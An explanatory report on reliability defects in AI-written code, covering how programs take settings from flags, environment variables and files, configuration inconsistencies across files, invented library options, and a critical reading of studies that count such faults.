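# Reliability defects in AI-written code: inconsistent configuration, invented options and measured quality

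## How do programs receive their settings, and what is a reliability defect?

A reliability defect is a fault that makes a program stop, or quietly do the wrong thing, in ordinary use. Programmers have always written such faults, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them too. These models produce a great deal of code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites statements by Google and Microsoft that AI was already writing more than 20% of their new code in 2025. Some faults are confined to a single line, while others are structural failures, in which each file looks right on its own but contradicts another file in the same project. Settings illustrate the difference well because one setting often passes through several files before the program uses it.

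### Four places a setting can come from

Configuration means the settings a program takes from outside its code, plus the defaults it uses when those settings are missing. *III. Config*, part of the Twelve-Factor App's rules for web applications, defines config more narrowly as whatever is likely to change between installations of a program, such as a database address or a password.

An imaginary program, `fetch`, downloads a web page and stops if the server sends nothing for too long. Its time limit can come from any of four sources.

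| Source | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line flag, typed after the program's name | `fetch --timeout 60` | One run |
| Environment variable, a named value that the operating system hands to the program | `export FETCH_TIMEOUT=60` | One terminal session |
| Configuration file | `timeout = 60` in `fetch.toml` | Until someone edits the file |
| Built-in default | `30`, written in the code | Until someone changes the code |

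If two sources give different values for a setting, the program needs an order of precedence. Usually, following the table from top to bottom, the flag overrides the environment variable, which overrides the file, which overrides the default. D'Aprano and Simpson (2022) both give this order in *Passing of configuration values or arguments into a program*, a thread on Python's discussion forum. Simpson reasons that a one-off change should override a lasting one. The same reasoning helps to decide where a setting belongs. clig.dev's *Command Line Interface Guidelines* recommend flags for settings that vary from run to run, environment variables for those specific to one person's machine, and a shared file for those that everyone on a project has in common.

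Inside `fetch`, a well-behaved time limit takes about ten lines of Python:

```python
parser.add_argument("--timeout", type=float)
args = parser.parse_args()

def choose_timeout(flag, env, file):
    if flag is not None:
        return flag
    if "FETCH_TIMEOUT" in env:
        return float(env["FETCH_TIMEOUT"])
    return float(file.get("timeout", 30))

timeout = choose_timeout(args.timeout, os.environ, settings)
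page = requests.get(url, timeout=timeout)
```

Suppose the user types `fetch --timeout 60`. The operating system passes on "60" as text, and the parser turns it into a number. Because the flag has a value, the function returns it immediately. The last line passes the number to `requests`, a Python library for fetching web pages, which treats it as seconds. Without the flag, `args.timeout` is empty, so the function checks the environment variable, then the file, and returns 30 if neither has a value. A programmer could easily break this by also setting a default of 30 in the first line. `args.timeout` would then never be empty, and the function would never reach the environment variable or the file.

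The operating system delivers flags and variables but enforces no order of precedence between them. Each program's own code has to do that, and programs differ. In the database tool Flyway, standard input (text piped in from another program) ranks between variables and files, according to Redgate's *Configuration Precedence*. Mendix's *General Best Practices for Managing Configuration File Precedence* states that the last definition wins, so a custom file can override an environment variable if the program processes the file later. JetBrains' coding tool Junie has two separate families of settings files, and no single order covers both, according to JetBrains' *config.json*.

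A setting's name can also vary with where it is set. In the data tool dbt, the setting that stops a run at the first failure is `fail_fast` in the project file, `DBT_FAIL_FAST` in the environment and `--fail-fast` on the command line, so anyone who knows one spelling can work out the others. Some names in other tools break this pattern. JetBrains' *Environment variables* pairs `JUNIE_MODEL` with `--model`, as one would guess, but `JUNIE_LLM_PROVIDER` with `--provider` and `JUNIE_MODEL_LOCATIONS` with the singular `--model-location`. A programmer or language model that extends the pattern will get the last two wrong.

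The effect of a wrong guess depends on the source. The essay *Flags are great for configuration* (2019) points out that a mistyped flag produces an error message, while a mistyped environment variable produces no warning. With the mistyped variable, the program finds nothing under the name it looks for and falls back on the next source.

Published guides also differ on some points. The Twelve-Factor App recommends putting passwords and other credentials in environment variables, but clig.dev advises against this because variables leak easily into logs and other processes. Two files in one project can therefore each follow a reputable guide and still be inconsistent with each other.

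### How programmers store and check a project

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which the code-hosting site GitHub compares to a folder that holds all the project's files and their past versions. A commit records a change to one or more of those files, who made it and when. When a commit lists an AI tool as author or co-author, researchers can count it as an AI-authored commit. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers discuss and then accept or reject.

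Most projects also rely on outside packages, such as `requests` in the example above. GitHub's *Secure at every step* (2020) describes such a dependency as other software that a program needs to run. Developers usually declare dependencies in a dependency manifest. For Python, this may be a file named `requirements.txt` that lists one package per line, often with its version. Packages have dependencies of their own, and GitHub distinguishes these indirect dependencies from the direct ones that the project declares.

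A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields or arguments that a tool accepts. JSON Schema's *Creating your first schema* introduces a common format for schemas. A separate program, called a validator, checks data against the schema. If a schema for `fetch.toml` required `timeout` to be a number, the validator would reject the word "sixty". JSON Schema allows unlisted fields by default, so the validator would reject a misspelled field such as `time_out` only if the schema also forbade unlisted fields.

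Four ordinary checks come up again and again in studies of AI-written code, and they look at different things.

- A type checker compares the kinds of values that pass between parts of a program. If `fetch` handed the text "60" to a function that expects a number, a type checker could report it before anyone ran the code. But an environment variable's name is just text in quotation marks, and to a type checker `FETCH_TIMEOUT` and `FETCH_TIME_OUT` are equally good text.
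- A linter matches source code against a list of known bad patterns. Liu and colleagues used Pylint for Python and ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript. In one commit by Claude, ESLint found that the same settings object listed the key `lazyConnect` twice.
- A security scanner works in a similar way, with rules about dangerous operations. Liu and colleagues used Semgrep, whose rules cover several programming languages.
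- Tests run the program, or a piece of it, and compare the result with what the programmer expects. They examine only the situations that someone thought to write down. A test that always passes `--timeout` never touches the lines that read the environment.

Type checkers, linters and scanners are static analysis tools, which inspect code automatically without running it. Many projects run these checks and their tests automatically after every commit, a practice called continuous integration.

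### Defects, smells, weaknesses and inventions

Published counts of "issues" in AI-written code often add together things that differ a great deal in their consequences. A plain defect makes the program fail:

```python
sizes = []
average = sum(sizes) / len(sizes)
```

Every name in these lines exists and the syntax is valid, but the list is empty, so a division by zero stops the program.

A code smell is milder. Bergmann (2026), in *Code smells, explained*, treats smells as warning signs of poor code and not as bugs in themselves, and Real Python's *code smell* includes in its definition that the code still runs correctly. Liu and colleagues found this one in ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, where the coding tool Claude Code had wrapped it around the loading of a data file:

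```python
except:
    pass
```

The program works correctly unless the file is damaged. In that case, it keeps running, and anyone who later tries to find out why data is missing has no error message to start from.

Security researchers use the word weakness for a condition that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, which is the definition in OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. The assistant GitHub Copilot wrote the following, slightly shortened, in a networking project named hysteria2:

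```python
subprocess.run("systemctl stop hysteria-iptables.service",
               shell=True)
```

The command is fixed text, so an attacker cannot exploit it. If a later change put user input into that text, the second line would let the user add their own commands. A developer removed that line before this happened.

An invention is a reference to something that does not exist:

```python
import requests
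page = requests.get(url, retries=3)
```

The call reads naturally, and `urllib3`, which `requests` is built on, does have a `retries` argument. `requests.get` has none, so Python stops with an error. An invented option can also have no effect. If a model wrote `retries = 3` into `fetch.toml`, the program would run as before because none of its code reads that field, and the user would wrongly believe that failed downloads are retried three times.

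So the four "issues" here are two crashes and two pieces of code that work today. Real totals are split far less evenly. Liu and colleagues counted 484,366 issues in commits that named one of five AI assistants, collected up to March 2026. Smells made up 89.3% of them, correctness issues 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. Reading the total as a number of bugs would overstate the correctness issues almost seventeenfold. A low total can also understate the problem, since a project with three undefined names is in worse shape than one with three hundred unused arguments.

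The categories also overlap. In Intel's camera software librealsense, Copilot replaced a plain number with a named constant, `DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC`, without defining it. The program failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the missing definition more than three weeks later. This case is a defect because the program failed, and an invention because Copilot used a name that didn't exist. Liu and colleagues have no separate category for inventions and file undefined names under correctness, where they account for 23,856 of the 28,931 cases. They list a web request with no time limit as a potential security issue, although it could also be considered a reliability problem because the program may hang forever.

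Technical debt is the programmer Ward Cunningham's metaphor for shortcuts that make later changes take more work. *Technical Debt* (2019), on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, gives the example of a new feature that would take four days to add to a clearly organised program but takes six in a muddled one. The two extra days are the interest on the debt. Liu and colleagues use the term more broadly to cover smells, correctness issues and security issues, so "debt" in their results includes code that crashes.

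### From completing lines to writing whole projects

Early code generators had little need to keep files consistent with each other, because they completed the line or function that a programmer had begun. HumanEval, a benchmark from 2021, tested models on writing short, standalone functions. SWE-bench, from 2024, tested them on fixing reported problems in real repositories. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands over many steps until it has finished a task. According to *RepoZero* (2026), SWE-Agent and OpenHands were the first coding agents to work inside a repository.

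Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero2Repo* that in repair work the architecture, dependencies and build system already exist. An agent that adds a feature to `fetch` can search the code and find that the variable is named `FETCH_TIMEOUT`. An agent that starts from an empty folder has to choose the name itself, then use the same name, unit and default in every later file. *EvoCodeAgent* (2026) therefore treats writing a complete project as a different task from writing one function inside an existing project. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark for complete projects, success depends on consistency across files as well as correct code within each file.

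Early results support this. In *RepoGenesis*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) had coding tools build an entire repository from a written description of a web service. The models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated from 2025. Some tools produced services that started up every time, but the best score for functional correctness on the Python projects was 23.67%. Of the 277 failures the researchers classified, 139 (50.2%) came from inconsistency between files. The share was 62.6% in Python and 29.1% in Java, so the overall figure depends a good deal on the mix of languages.

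Newer agents do far better, though on different tasks. Yang and colleagues set 17 projects in October 2026, each to be built from an empty folder, and GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, passed every hidden test on 15 of them. Across all 18 combinations of model and tool, 121 finished attempts failed at least one test, but 95 of those still passed at least 90% of the tests. The researchers did not trace the failures to their causes, so it is unknown how many came from files that disagreed. A written contract gives the agents some help in avoiding such disagreements by fixing the names of commands and arguments in advance. Before the hidden tests run, the finished folder moves to a fresh environment, without any packages that the agent installed globally or any environment variables that it set while working, so a project that depends on any of these will fail.

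## How does AI-written code handle configuration inconsistently?

A configuration inconsistency is a disagreement between parts of one program about a setting: where it comes from, its name, its unit or its default. An imaginary web service shows how one arises. The service builds reports from other companies' websites. Its server accepts a request, hands the job to a separate worker process and waits for the answer, while the worker fetches the website. Suppose that a language model wrote the server, the worker and the manual in three separate sessions:

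```python
# server.py
parser.add_argument("--timeout", type=float, default=30)
args = parser.parse_args()
report = ask_worker(job, wait=args.timeout)

# worker.py
limit = float(os.environ.get("REQUEST_TIMEOUT", "10"))
page = requests.get(job.url, timeout=limit)
```

```
manual.md
Set TIMEOUT_SECONDS to change the time limit.
```

One website takes 25 seconds to start responding, so the operator runs the server with `--timeout 60`. Reports from that website still fail after ten seconds.

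| What the operator sets | Server waits | Worker waits | Report from the slow website |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--timeout 60` | 60 s | 10 s | Fails after 10 s |
| `--timeout 120` | 120 s | 10 s | Fails after 10 s |
| `TIMEOUT_SECONDS=60`, following the manual | 30 s | 10 s | Fails after 10 s |
| `REQUEST_TIMEOUT=60`, after reading the code | 30 s | 60 s | Arrives after 25 s |

The last row shows only a partial fix. A website that needs 40 seconds would still fail, this time because the server stops waiting after 30. The operator has to set both the flag and the variable whenever the limit changes.

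The error message is about the website. `requests` reports that the read timed out and gives the limit it used, ten seconds. An attentive operator might wonder where the ten came from, but most people would conclude, correctly, that the website is slow.

The settings trigger no message, because each component handles them as its own code prescribes. The server's parser accepts `--timeout`. `REQUEST_TIMEOUT` is not set, so the worker uses its default. The operating system passes on `TIMEOUT_SECONDS` like any other variable, because it has no list of the names that programs read. The code also passes a type checker, since every value that should be a number is one. Tests that run the server with a stand-in for the worker, and the worker on its own, would pass too. A test would have to start both processes together, with a changed limit and a slow website, to expose the mistake.

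### The forms it takes

Most of the operator's trouble arises because the server takes the limit from a flag and the worker takes it from the environment. Even if both files read the same sources, they could still disagree about which source overrides the other, as separate programs do. The order sometimes differs between settings in a single program. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the flag `--model` overrides the variable `ANTHROPIC_MODEL`, but the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EFFORT_LEVEL` overrides the flag `--effort`. Anthropic documents both rules, so this is not a defect, but anyone who infers one from the other will be wrong.

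A value typed directly into the code is also a source of configuration. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compares code that people and language models wrote for the same tasks, including logging users in through another company's service. A human answer reads the application's secret from its configuration. Mistral Small 4's answer includes security steps that the human one lacks, but it writes the secret directly into the code. If an operator later changed the secret in the configuration, that code would keep using the old one.

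When each file names the same setting separately, the names can end up inconsistent. `--timeout`, `REQUEST_TIMEOUT` and `TIMEOUT_SECONDS` are all sensible names, so a reviewer who looks at one file at a time has no reason to object. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) catalogues problems in programs that use MCP, a standard way for AI applications to call outside tools. Five of the problems involve environment variables, some of them missing or misnamed, five involve command-line syntax and arguments, and four involve configuration files with the wrong name or in the wrong folder. The catalogue covers MCP software regardless of who or what wrote it, so it doesn't show how often language models cause these problems.

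Two files can read the same variable from the same source and still differ in its default or unit. If one file falls back on 10 when `REQUEST_TIMEOUT` is missing and the other falls back on 30, the program misbehaves only for people who never set the variable. A difference in units affects people who do set it. The Python library `requests` takes timeouts in seconds, whereas the JavaScript library axios takes them in milliseconds. A worker rewritten in JavaScript could therefore read a limit of 60, meant as seconds, and time out after 0.06 seconds.

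Some defaults are right on only one operating system. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) includes a model's patch that chooses a data folder for the linter Pylint. The patch uses the environment variable `XDG_DATA_HOME` if it is set, and otherwise a fixed path that follows Linux conventions. The human programmer's fix uses a small library that picks the folder according to each operating system's conventions.

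AI-written code can also rely on a default that another part of the program controls, even when the prompt says that the default is off. *Safe by Accident* (2026) tests database code in two connection modes. In the default mode, the database groups changes so that a crash midway does not leave half of them in place. In autocommit mode, it saves each change immediately, so code that relies on the grouping is unsafe. Language models specialised in code and run locally wrote code that was unsafe in autocommit mode 78% of the time. When the prompt stated that the connection was in that mode, they still did so 74% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Given the same information, a model accessed over the internet wrote unsafe code 35% of the time, even with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

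Other settings have to match each other. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in which GitHub Copilot updated the encryption library OpenSSL from version 3.5.1 to 3.5.2. The script that downloads the library checks the download against a stored checksum, a value computed from the file's contents. Copilot replaced the checksum with an invalid one, so the script would have downloaded the right version and then rejected it.

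That mismatch would have stopped the script, but a less visible one exposed the source code of Claude Code. *VibeGuard* (2026) traces the leak to a missing or incomplete list of files to leave out of the published package. A bug in Bun, the software that built the package, made this worse by adding source maps, which link a finished program back to its original code. Claude Code's development lead had said that Claude Code wrote 100% of the lead's own contributions to the product, but this doesn't show whether a person or a model was responsible for the list.

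A variable is undeclared when the code reads it but no file in the project lists it, so the next person to install the program can't know that it needs a value. If the variable is missing, Python's `os.environ["MAPS_KEY"]` stops the program with an error that names it, while `os.environ.get("MAPS_KEY")` returns `None` and lets the program continue. *Flama* (2026), a Python framework for web services, has a settings reader that raises an error if a setting has no default and is absent from both the environment and the configuration file. But its example of a time limit has a default of 30, so a misspelled variable would go unnoticed, as it did in the worker.

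`TIMEOUT_SECONDS` is the opposite case, a documented option that no code reads. *DocPrism* (2025), a study of mismatches between code and documentation, uses the term "over-promise" for documented behaviour that the code lacks. Prominent, carefully reviewed projects also have contradictions of this general kind. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) ran a detector over 1,000 recent commits from each of six popular projects, including Linux and React, and confirmed 244 documentation errors that those commits had introduced. These cover every sort of factual error, such as the old name of a renamed function, and not only dead options. The detector also found an older mismatch in AutoGPT, where the instructions allowed Node.js 16.10 or later but the project's manifest required version 22.

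### The patchwork study

Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, come closest to counting such faults in AI-written code. They call code with structural failures "patchwork". Their detector turns a repository into eight graphs that record, for example, the imports between files and the settings the project declares. It then finds links whose targets are missing and sorts them into eight categories. The table gives the number of findings in each category, first in code that two models wrote for the study and then in existing AI-written projects.

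| Category | What goes wrong | 336 pieces of generated code | 43 real repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource coherence | Code needs a file or data field that does not exist, or a function can end without returning the value it declares | 29 | 270 |
| Cross-file contracts | Two files disagree about what they share, such as `user_name` and `username` | 18 | 5 |
| Build and configuration | Code assumes a setting that the project does not declare | 12 | 148 |
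| Dependency hallucination | Code imports a package that the project does not list or that does not exist | 3 | 474 |
| Phantom internal API | Code calls a function that is missing or works differently | 3 | 177 |
| Symbol resolution | A name in the code refers to nothing | 2 | 62 |
| Control flow | Code is unreachable, repeated or stuck in an endless loop | 0 | 16 |
| Security structure | One web address lacks the login check that similar ones have | 0 | 0 |
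| Total | | 67 | 1,152 |

The configuration rule requires a matching declaration in the project for every setting that new code takes for granted. As Mothukuri and Parizi define it, the rule extends to the file where the program starts, the way files import one another and the settings of the web framework. The algorithm they publish for it covers environment variables alone. It has four steps:

1. Collect every risky read of an environment variable. In Python this is the form `os.environ["KEY"]`, and in TypeScript it is `process.env.KEY` without a fallback.
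2. Drop the reads that the code protects, either by catching the error, by checking first that the variable exists or by supplying a fallback value.
3. List the names that the project declares in `.env`, `.env.example`, `docker-compose.yml` and its settings files.
4. Report each remaining read whose name is not on the list, with its file and line.

A finding is an unprotected read of a name that has not been declared. Each such read counts separately, so a program that reads one undeclared variable in five places has five findings.

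This algorithm reports nothing for the web service with the three names. The server's limit comes from a flag, which the algorithm does not collect, and it leaves out the worker's variable because the code gives it a default. It does not check the manual either. The study's configuration column therefore counts undeclared variables that code reads without providing for their absence. It does not count settings that come from different sources or use different units, and it includes an inconsistent name only where the code has no default.

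For the controlled part, Mothukuri and Parizi took ten established open-source repositories built on the Python web frameworks Django and FastAPI or the TypeScript web frameworks Express and Next.js. They derived 60 tasks from the repositories' histories: 30 that affect a single file, 20 that affect several and 10 that cut across the whole project. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each task had up to four prompts, which differed in how much of the project they included. Both models answered all four prompts for 36 tasks. Only GPT-4o received the other 24 tasks, with just the two shortest prompts for each. GPT-4o therefore produced 192 answers, or generations, and Claude produced 144.

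The 67 findings came from 42 of the 336 generations (12.5%). The two models had similar overall rates (25 of 192 generations for GPT-4o, or 13.0%, and 17 of 144 for Claude, or 11.8%) but made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o produced all 18 contract findings and all 8 that involve imports, while Claude produced 22 of the 29 resource findings. Each model produced six configuration findings. Type checkers caught 2 of the 67 findings, both functions that could end without a return value. The tests, two security scanners and a set of simple text patterns caught none, so all twelve configuration findings would have passed the usual checks.

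The configuration findings varied with the prompt in an interesting way.

| What the prompt contained | Generations | Configuration findings | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task description only | 96 | 4 | 8 |
| Also 2–5 files from the same folder | 96 | 2 | 17 |
| Also 10 files chosen for their similarity to the task | 72 | 6 | 24 |
| Also the 5–15 files that the task really involved | 72 | 0 | 18 |

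With the right files in the prompt, the models read no undeclared variables. With ten similar files, they read undeclared variables six times, more often than with no files, although that prompt had fewer generations. A plausible reason is that the file that declares a project's variables seldom resembles the code that uses them, so a similarity search misses it. Mothukuri and Parizi also suggest that the right files help a model identify the right variables.

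However, twelve findings is a small number. If the right files made no difference and every finding were independent, there would be about a 3.5% chance of seeing none in 72 generations. But one generation can contain several findings, so they are not independent. If all twelve came from six generations, that chance would be about 19%. The result is plausible but should be tested on a larger sample.

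Tasks that cut across the project had about three times as many configuration and contract findings per generation as other tasks. Mothukuri and Parizi give a "finding incidence" of 44.6% for these tasks, compared with 16.1% for single-file tasks and 13.4% for tasks with several files. These percentages correspond to findings per generation (25 in 56, 27 in 168 and 15 in 112), not the share of generations with a finding. The 67 findings came from 42 generations, so some generations had more than one. The share of cross-cutting generations with a finding is unknown.

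The owners of the 43 real repositories had built them with AI tools such as Cursor, Gemini, Copilot and Lovable. The detector analysed 1,581 files and reported at least one problem in 35 of the repositories (81.4%). One of them, hypertropher-app, is a web application of 72 files that passed strict type checking and a security scan. Seven of its eleven findings concern four configuration variables, which hold addresses and keys for the database service Supabase and for Google Maps. Three database files and the page layout read these variables, but no file in the repository declares them. Another project, VoiceTradeWithSchwab, which lets its user trade shares by voice, had 92 findings, including trading settings that the code reads without any protection.

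### How far the numbers can be trusted

An undeclared variable is weak evidence of a fault, because it may be set outside the repository. Developers routinely keep `.env`, where the variables may well be set, out of the repository because it holds passwords. Variables can also be set on the hosting platform. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prepares web projects for the hosting platform Render and sends configuration values to the running service only through Render's programming interface. A project deployed this way can work even though its repository contains none of those values. The owner of hypertropher-app could resolve all seven configuration findings for their own deployment by filling in four fields on a settings page. Anyone else who copied the project would still have to find the four names by reading the code. The missing list is therefore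 a real gap in the project's instructions, but it may never cause a failure for the owner.

The effect of a missing variable also depends on the language. In Python, reading it with `os.environ["KEY"]` crashes the program. In JavaScript and TypeScript, reading an absent `process.env.KEY` returns `undefined` without a crash. Mothukuri and Parizi note this for hypertropher-app, although they also write that every configuration finding would crash the program if the variable were absent. What happens after `undefined` is returned depends on the code that receives it. A database library may fail to start without an address and give a clear error, while a map may just not load.

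If a time limit is missing from the configuration and the code multiplies it by 1,000 to get milliseconds, the result is "not a number", and Node.js sets the timer to one millisecond. The algorithm would miss this case because it leaves out reads inside arithmetic.

Mothukuri and Parizi checked the detector's precision, the share of its reports that are correct. They reviewed all 20 findings in four categories, including the twelve on configuration, and confirmed every one. A finding counted as correct if the project contained no matching declaration, whether or not anyone had seen the program fail. For the 47 resource and contract findings, they adjusted the detector until it stopped producing the false alarms they had noticed, which is a weaker guarantee than an independent check. They did not measure recall, the share of real faults that the detector finds. It overlooks every variable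 with a default, so the true number of configuration inconsistencies could be much higher than twelve.

The figures from the real repositories are less reliable. Mothukuri and Parizi report no precision for the 1,152 findings, and their counts are inconsistent. They name hypertropher-app, with 11 findings, and VoiceTradeWithSchwab, with 92, as the two repositories with the most. No other repository could then have more than 11, so the 35 affected repositories could have at most 92 + 34 × 11 = 466 findings in total. Either the ranking or one of the counts must be wrong.

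The total also counts some mistakes more than once. The detector passes its list of suspicious packages to the checks for symbols and internal functions, so a single missing package can appear in three categories. It also treats a Python package's name in the code as its name in the public registry, so it can raise a false alarm for a package such as PyYAML, which code imports as `yaml`. Those three categories make up 713 of the 1,152 findings. The 148 configuration findings do not have this problem, though the detector counts repeated reads of one variable separately.

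There is also no human baseline, because Mothukuri and Parizi did not run the detector on ordinary projects of similar size. Omissions like these are easy to make without AI. Khalid and colleagues' tool repairs projects partly from fixed templates, with no model involved. In tests, it had to undo four of these template repairs, but the problem disappeared once the templates declared the environment variables they read.

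Both models date from 2024 and wrote whole files from a fixed prompt. A current coding agent can search the project for the declaration before writing, which may bring it closer to the condition with no configuration findings, but it may equally stop searching after ten similar files.

### One developer's command-line tool

Moss is a command-line tool for analysing code. In Rhizome Lab's *LLM Code Consistency*, Moss's developer reviewed in December 2025 what language models had done to the tool's Rust and Python versions. Many commands need a folder to analyse. Some of the Python commands took the folder as a bare word after the command's name, and others took it after the flag `--directory`, which was shortened to `-C` in some commands and `-d` in others. The developer rated this the worst inconsistency for users because they couldn't form a habit that worked everywhere. The same day, the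 developer changed the short flag to `-C` in all commands.

The notes also describe duplicated code that could make the commands inconsistent. About 20 Python commands had their own copy of the code that checks the folder, and about 29 had their own code for choosing an output format, roughly 150 nearly identical lines in all. In the Rust version, all 33 commands began with the same three lines to find the project's main folder. Each copy worked, but a later change to one could make it differ from the rest. The error messages had already diverged, with different commands describing the same error in different words.

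Rhizome Lab attributes the drift to a model writing each command without seeing the others. That explanation fits the experiments in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which found that an agent lacking a fact it needs often guesses the value instead of stopping.

The notes are one developer's account of one project. They leave out which models were used and how many commands departed from the usual form. A team of people who never read each other's code might have produced the same inconsistency. It is also milder than the inconsistency in the web service, because someone who types `-d` where a command uses `-C` will usually get an error message and can fix the mistake in seconds.

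### No direct count of mixed sources

No study published by early December 2026 appears to count how often AI-written programs take one setting partly from a flag and partly from an environment variable, for either 2024 or 2026 models. Research on related questions gives some indirect evidence.

Tufano and colleagues compiled the most detailed list of problems that developers attribute to AI-written code, with 87 types. The list draws on 230 commits that fixed such problems, 453 exchanges with ChatGPT that revealed an error, and interviews with 20 developers and researchers. Configuration and infrastructure account for 6.1% of the cases. Most of these involve wrong library versions, repository settings, or build and test scripts. The closest entry to an undeclared variable is "non-existing environment configuration", which has one case, from an interview. The list has no entry for settings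 that are read from mixed sources or named inconsistently.

Their absence does not show that they are rare, because a commit could enter the study only if someone had noticed a fault, blamed an AI tool for it and said so in the description of the fix. The operator in the timeout example, who sets `REQUEST_TIMEOUT`, might complain about the manual but would leave no such record. Tufano and colleagues also put some configuration mistakes in other categories. In one conversation, ChatGPT's settings for the styling tool Tailwind CSS made it scan the entire project instead of only the web pages. This counts as a performance problem because the only symptom was extra work. The commits end in October 2025, so they do not cover 2026 models.

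*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) covers three coding agents and fifty programming tasks, but the "environment" in its title means the packages a program needs, not its environment variables. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examines 8,031 pull requests by agents, focusing on the files that control automatic building and testing. Builds succeeded 75.59% of the time when agents changed those files and 74.87% of the time after other changes. Agents therefore seem no worse at editing this kind of configuration file than at editing code. But a successful build is a weak test of consistency, because a variable that is set but never read would not make the build fail.

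In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested the most recent models discussed here, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file for agents asks for one convention and all the existing code follows another, then had both agents add a feature to each project. In 649 of 720 choices (90.1%), the new code followed the file and so disagreed with the rest of the project. Because the researchers planted the conflicts, the results don't measure how often agents write inconsistent code in ordinary projects. If an outdated instruction file still listed `TIMEOUT_SECONDS`, an agent might well write new code that reads it, and the service would then have a third working name for its time limit.

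Xu and Wu tested 16 kinds of convention, and configuration was one of only two in which Claude Code followed the file less than half of the time. Codex CLI still followed the file in most of its configuration choices. Each kind of convention appeared in 11 or 12 projects, and each agent worked on every project twice, so Claude Code's better result on configuration is based on 22 to 24 choices.

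## How often do models invent options, parameters and settings?

A setting can also be wrong because it does not exist, like the `retries` argument in the earlier call to `requests.get`. An invented option may be a flag, parameter, argument or configuration key. Models also invent whole functions. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, which calls a function that does not exist in the Python library NumPy. Published counts often combine invented functions, invented options and omitted options, so it is hard to say how common invented options are on their own.

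### What an invented option looks like and when it fails

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, print a call that Google's model CodeGemma-7B wrote. It uses boto3, the Python library for Amazon's cloud service AWS. With shorter values, the call looks like this:

```python
client.complete_lifecycle_action(
    LifecycleHookName="drain",
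    AutoScalingGroupName="web",
    LifecycleActionResult="CONTINUE",
    LifecycleHookToken=token,
)
```

The function and the first three arguments exist, but the fourth should be `LifecycleActionToken`. The model's version is a sensible guess, since the function also takes a `LifecycleHookName`. boto3 checks the arguments against its own list before it contacts AWS, so the call stops with an error that names the unknown argument. The error appears only when the program reaches that line, which may be months later if the line handles a rare situation.

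Some libraries ignore options they do not recognise. JavaScript's built-in function for web requests is one of them:

```javascript
const page = await fetch(url, { timeout: 5000 });
```

JavaScript's built-in `fetch` function has no `timeout` option, so a request that uses this option to set a five-second limit runs without the limit and without a warning. Version 2 of node-fetch, a popular replacement for the built-in function, has the option, and a call to it looks the same. TypeScript's type checker would report the mistake.

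An invented flag in a shell command usually produces an error straight away, but the damage can spread further:

```
curl --retries 3 "$url" > page.html
```

The download program curl has a `--retry` flag but no `--retries` flag, so it stops with an error if a script uses `--retries`. If the script redirects curl's output to `page.html`, the shell empties that file before curl starts. A shell script normally continues after a failed command, so the next line would work with an empty file. A wrong flag can also be valid but mean something else. The file-listing command `ls` has a `--sort` option, but it treats `-sort`, with one hyphen, as four valid single-letter options and lists the files oldest first without any error.

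Terraform is a tool that sets up cloud infrastructure from a description in text files. Each file lists resources, such as servers or storage, with their arguments and with nested groups of arguments called blocks. A plug-in for each cloud, the provider, contains the schema for all of them. This file asks AWS for a storage bucket that keeps old versions of its contents:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
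  bucket = "example-reports"

  versioning_configuration {
    status = "Enabled"
  }
}
```

*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) lists this block among the typical mistakes of three models and attributes it to outdated knowledge. But the block mixes two generations of the provider, and no version accepts the combination. The old generation had a `versioning` block inside the bucket, while the new one has a `versioning_configuration` block inside a separate resource.

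Terraform works in stages, and an error can appear at any of them. The command `terraform init` downloads the provider, `validate` compares the file with the schema, `plan` works out what to change and `apply` makes the changes. The misplaced block fails at `validate`, before Terraform creates anything in the cloud. An invented value can get much further. If a file specifies the server type `t3.gigantic`, the provider treats the value as ordinary text, and the error normally comes from AWS during `apply`. Terraform may already have created other resources by then, and it does not remove them.

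Terraform's response to an undeclared variable also depends on how its value is set. Suppose a model invents a variable named `retention` that no file declares. If the user sets it with a command-line flag, Terraform stops with an error. If the value is in a variable definitions file, Terraform prints a warning. If it comes from an environment variable, Terraform ignores it.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, give a rough idea of how often code with invented names would fail. They asked 17 language models to use plausible but nonexistent things, such as packages, library features and compiler flags. Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the 1,297 answers that went along with the request. In 77% of them, the code installed, imported or called something that does not exist. Another 18% would run, because the models had written ordinary working code and used the invented name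 only in a comment, a function's name or the explanation. An automatic check of names would not catch these. Claude classified the answers by reading the code, so the 77% could include some options that a tool would silently ignore.

### Library functions that few programs use

Jain and colleagues built a benchmark called CloudAPIBench to find out whether models know rarely used functions less well than common ones. It has 622 tasks in Python and works as follows:

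1. The researchers took functions from the libraries for AWS and for Microsoft's cloud, Azure. They counted how often each name appears in the relevant files of The Stack v2, a large collection of public code used to train models.
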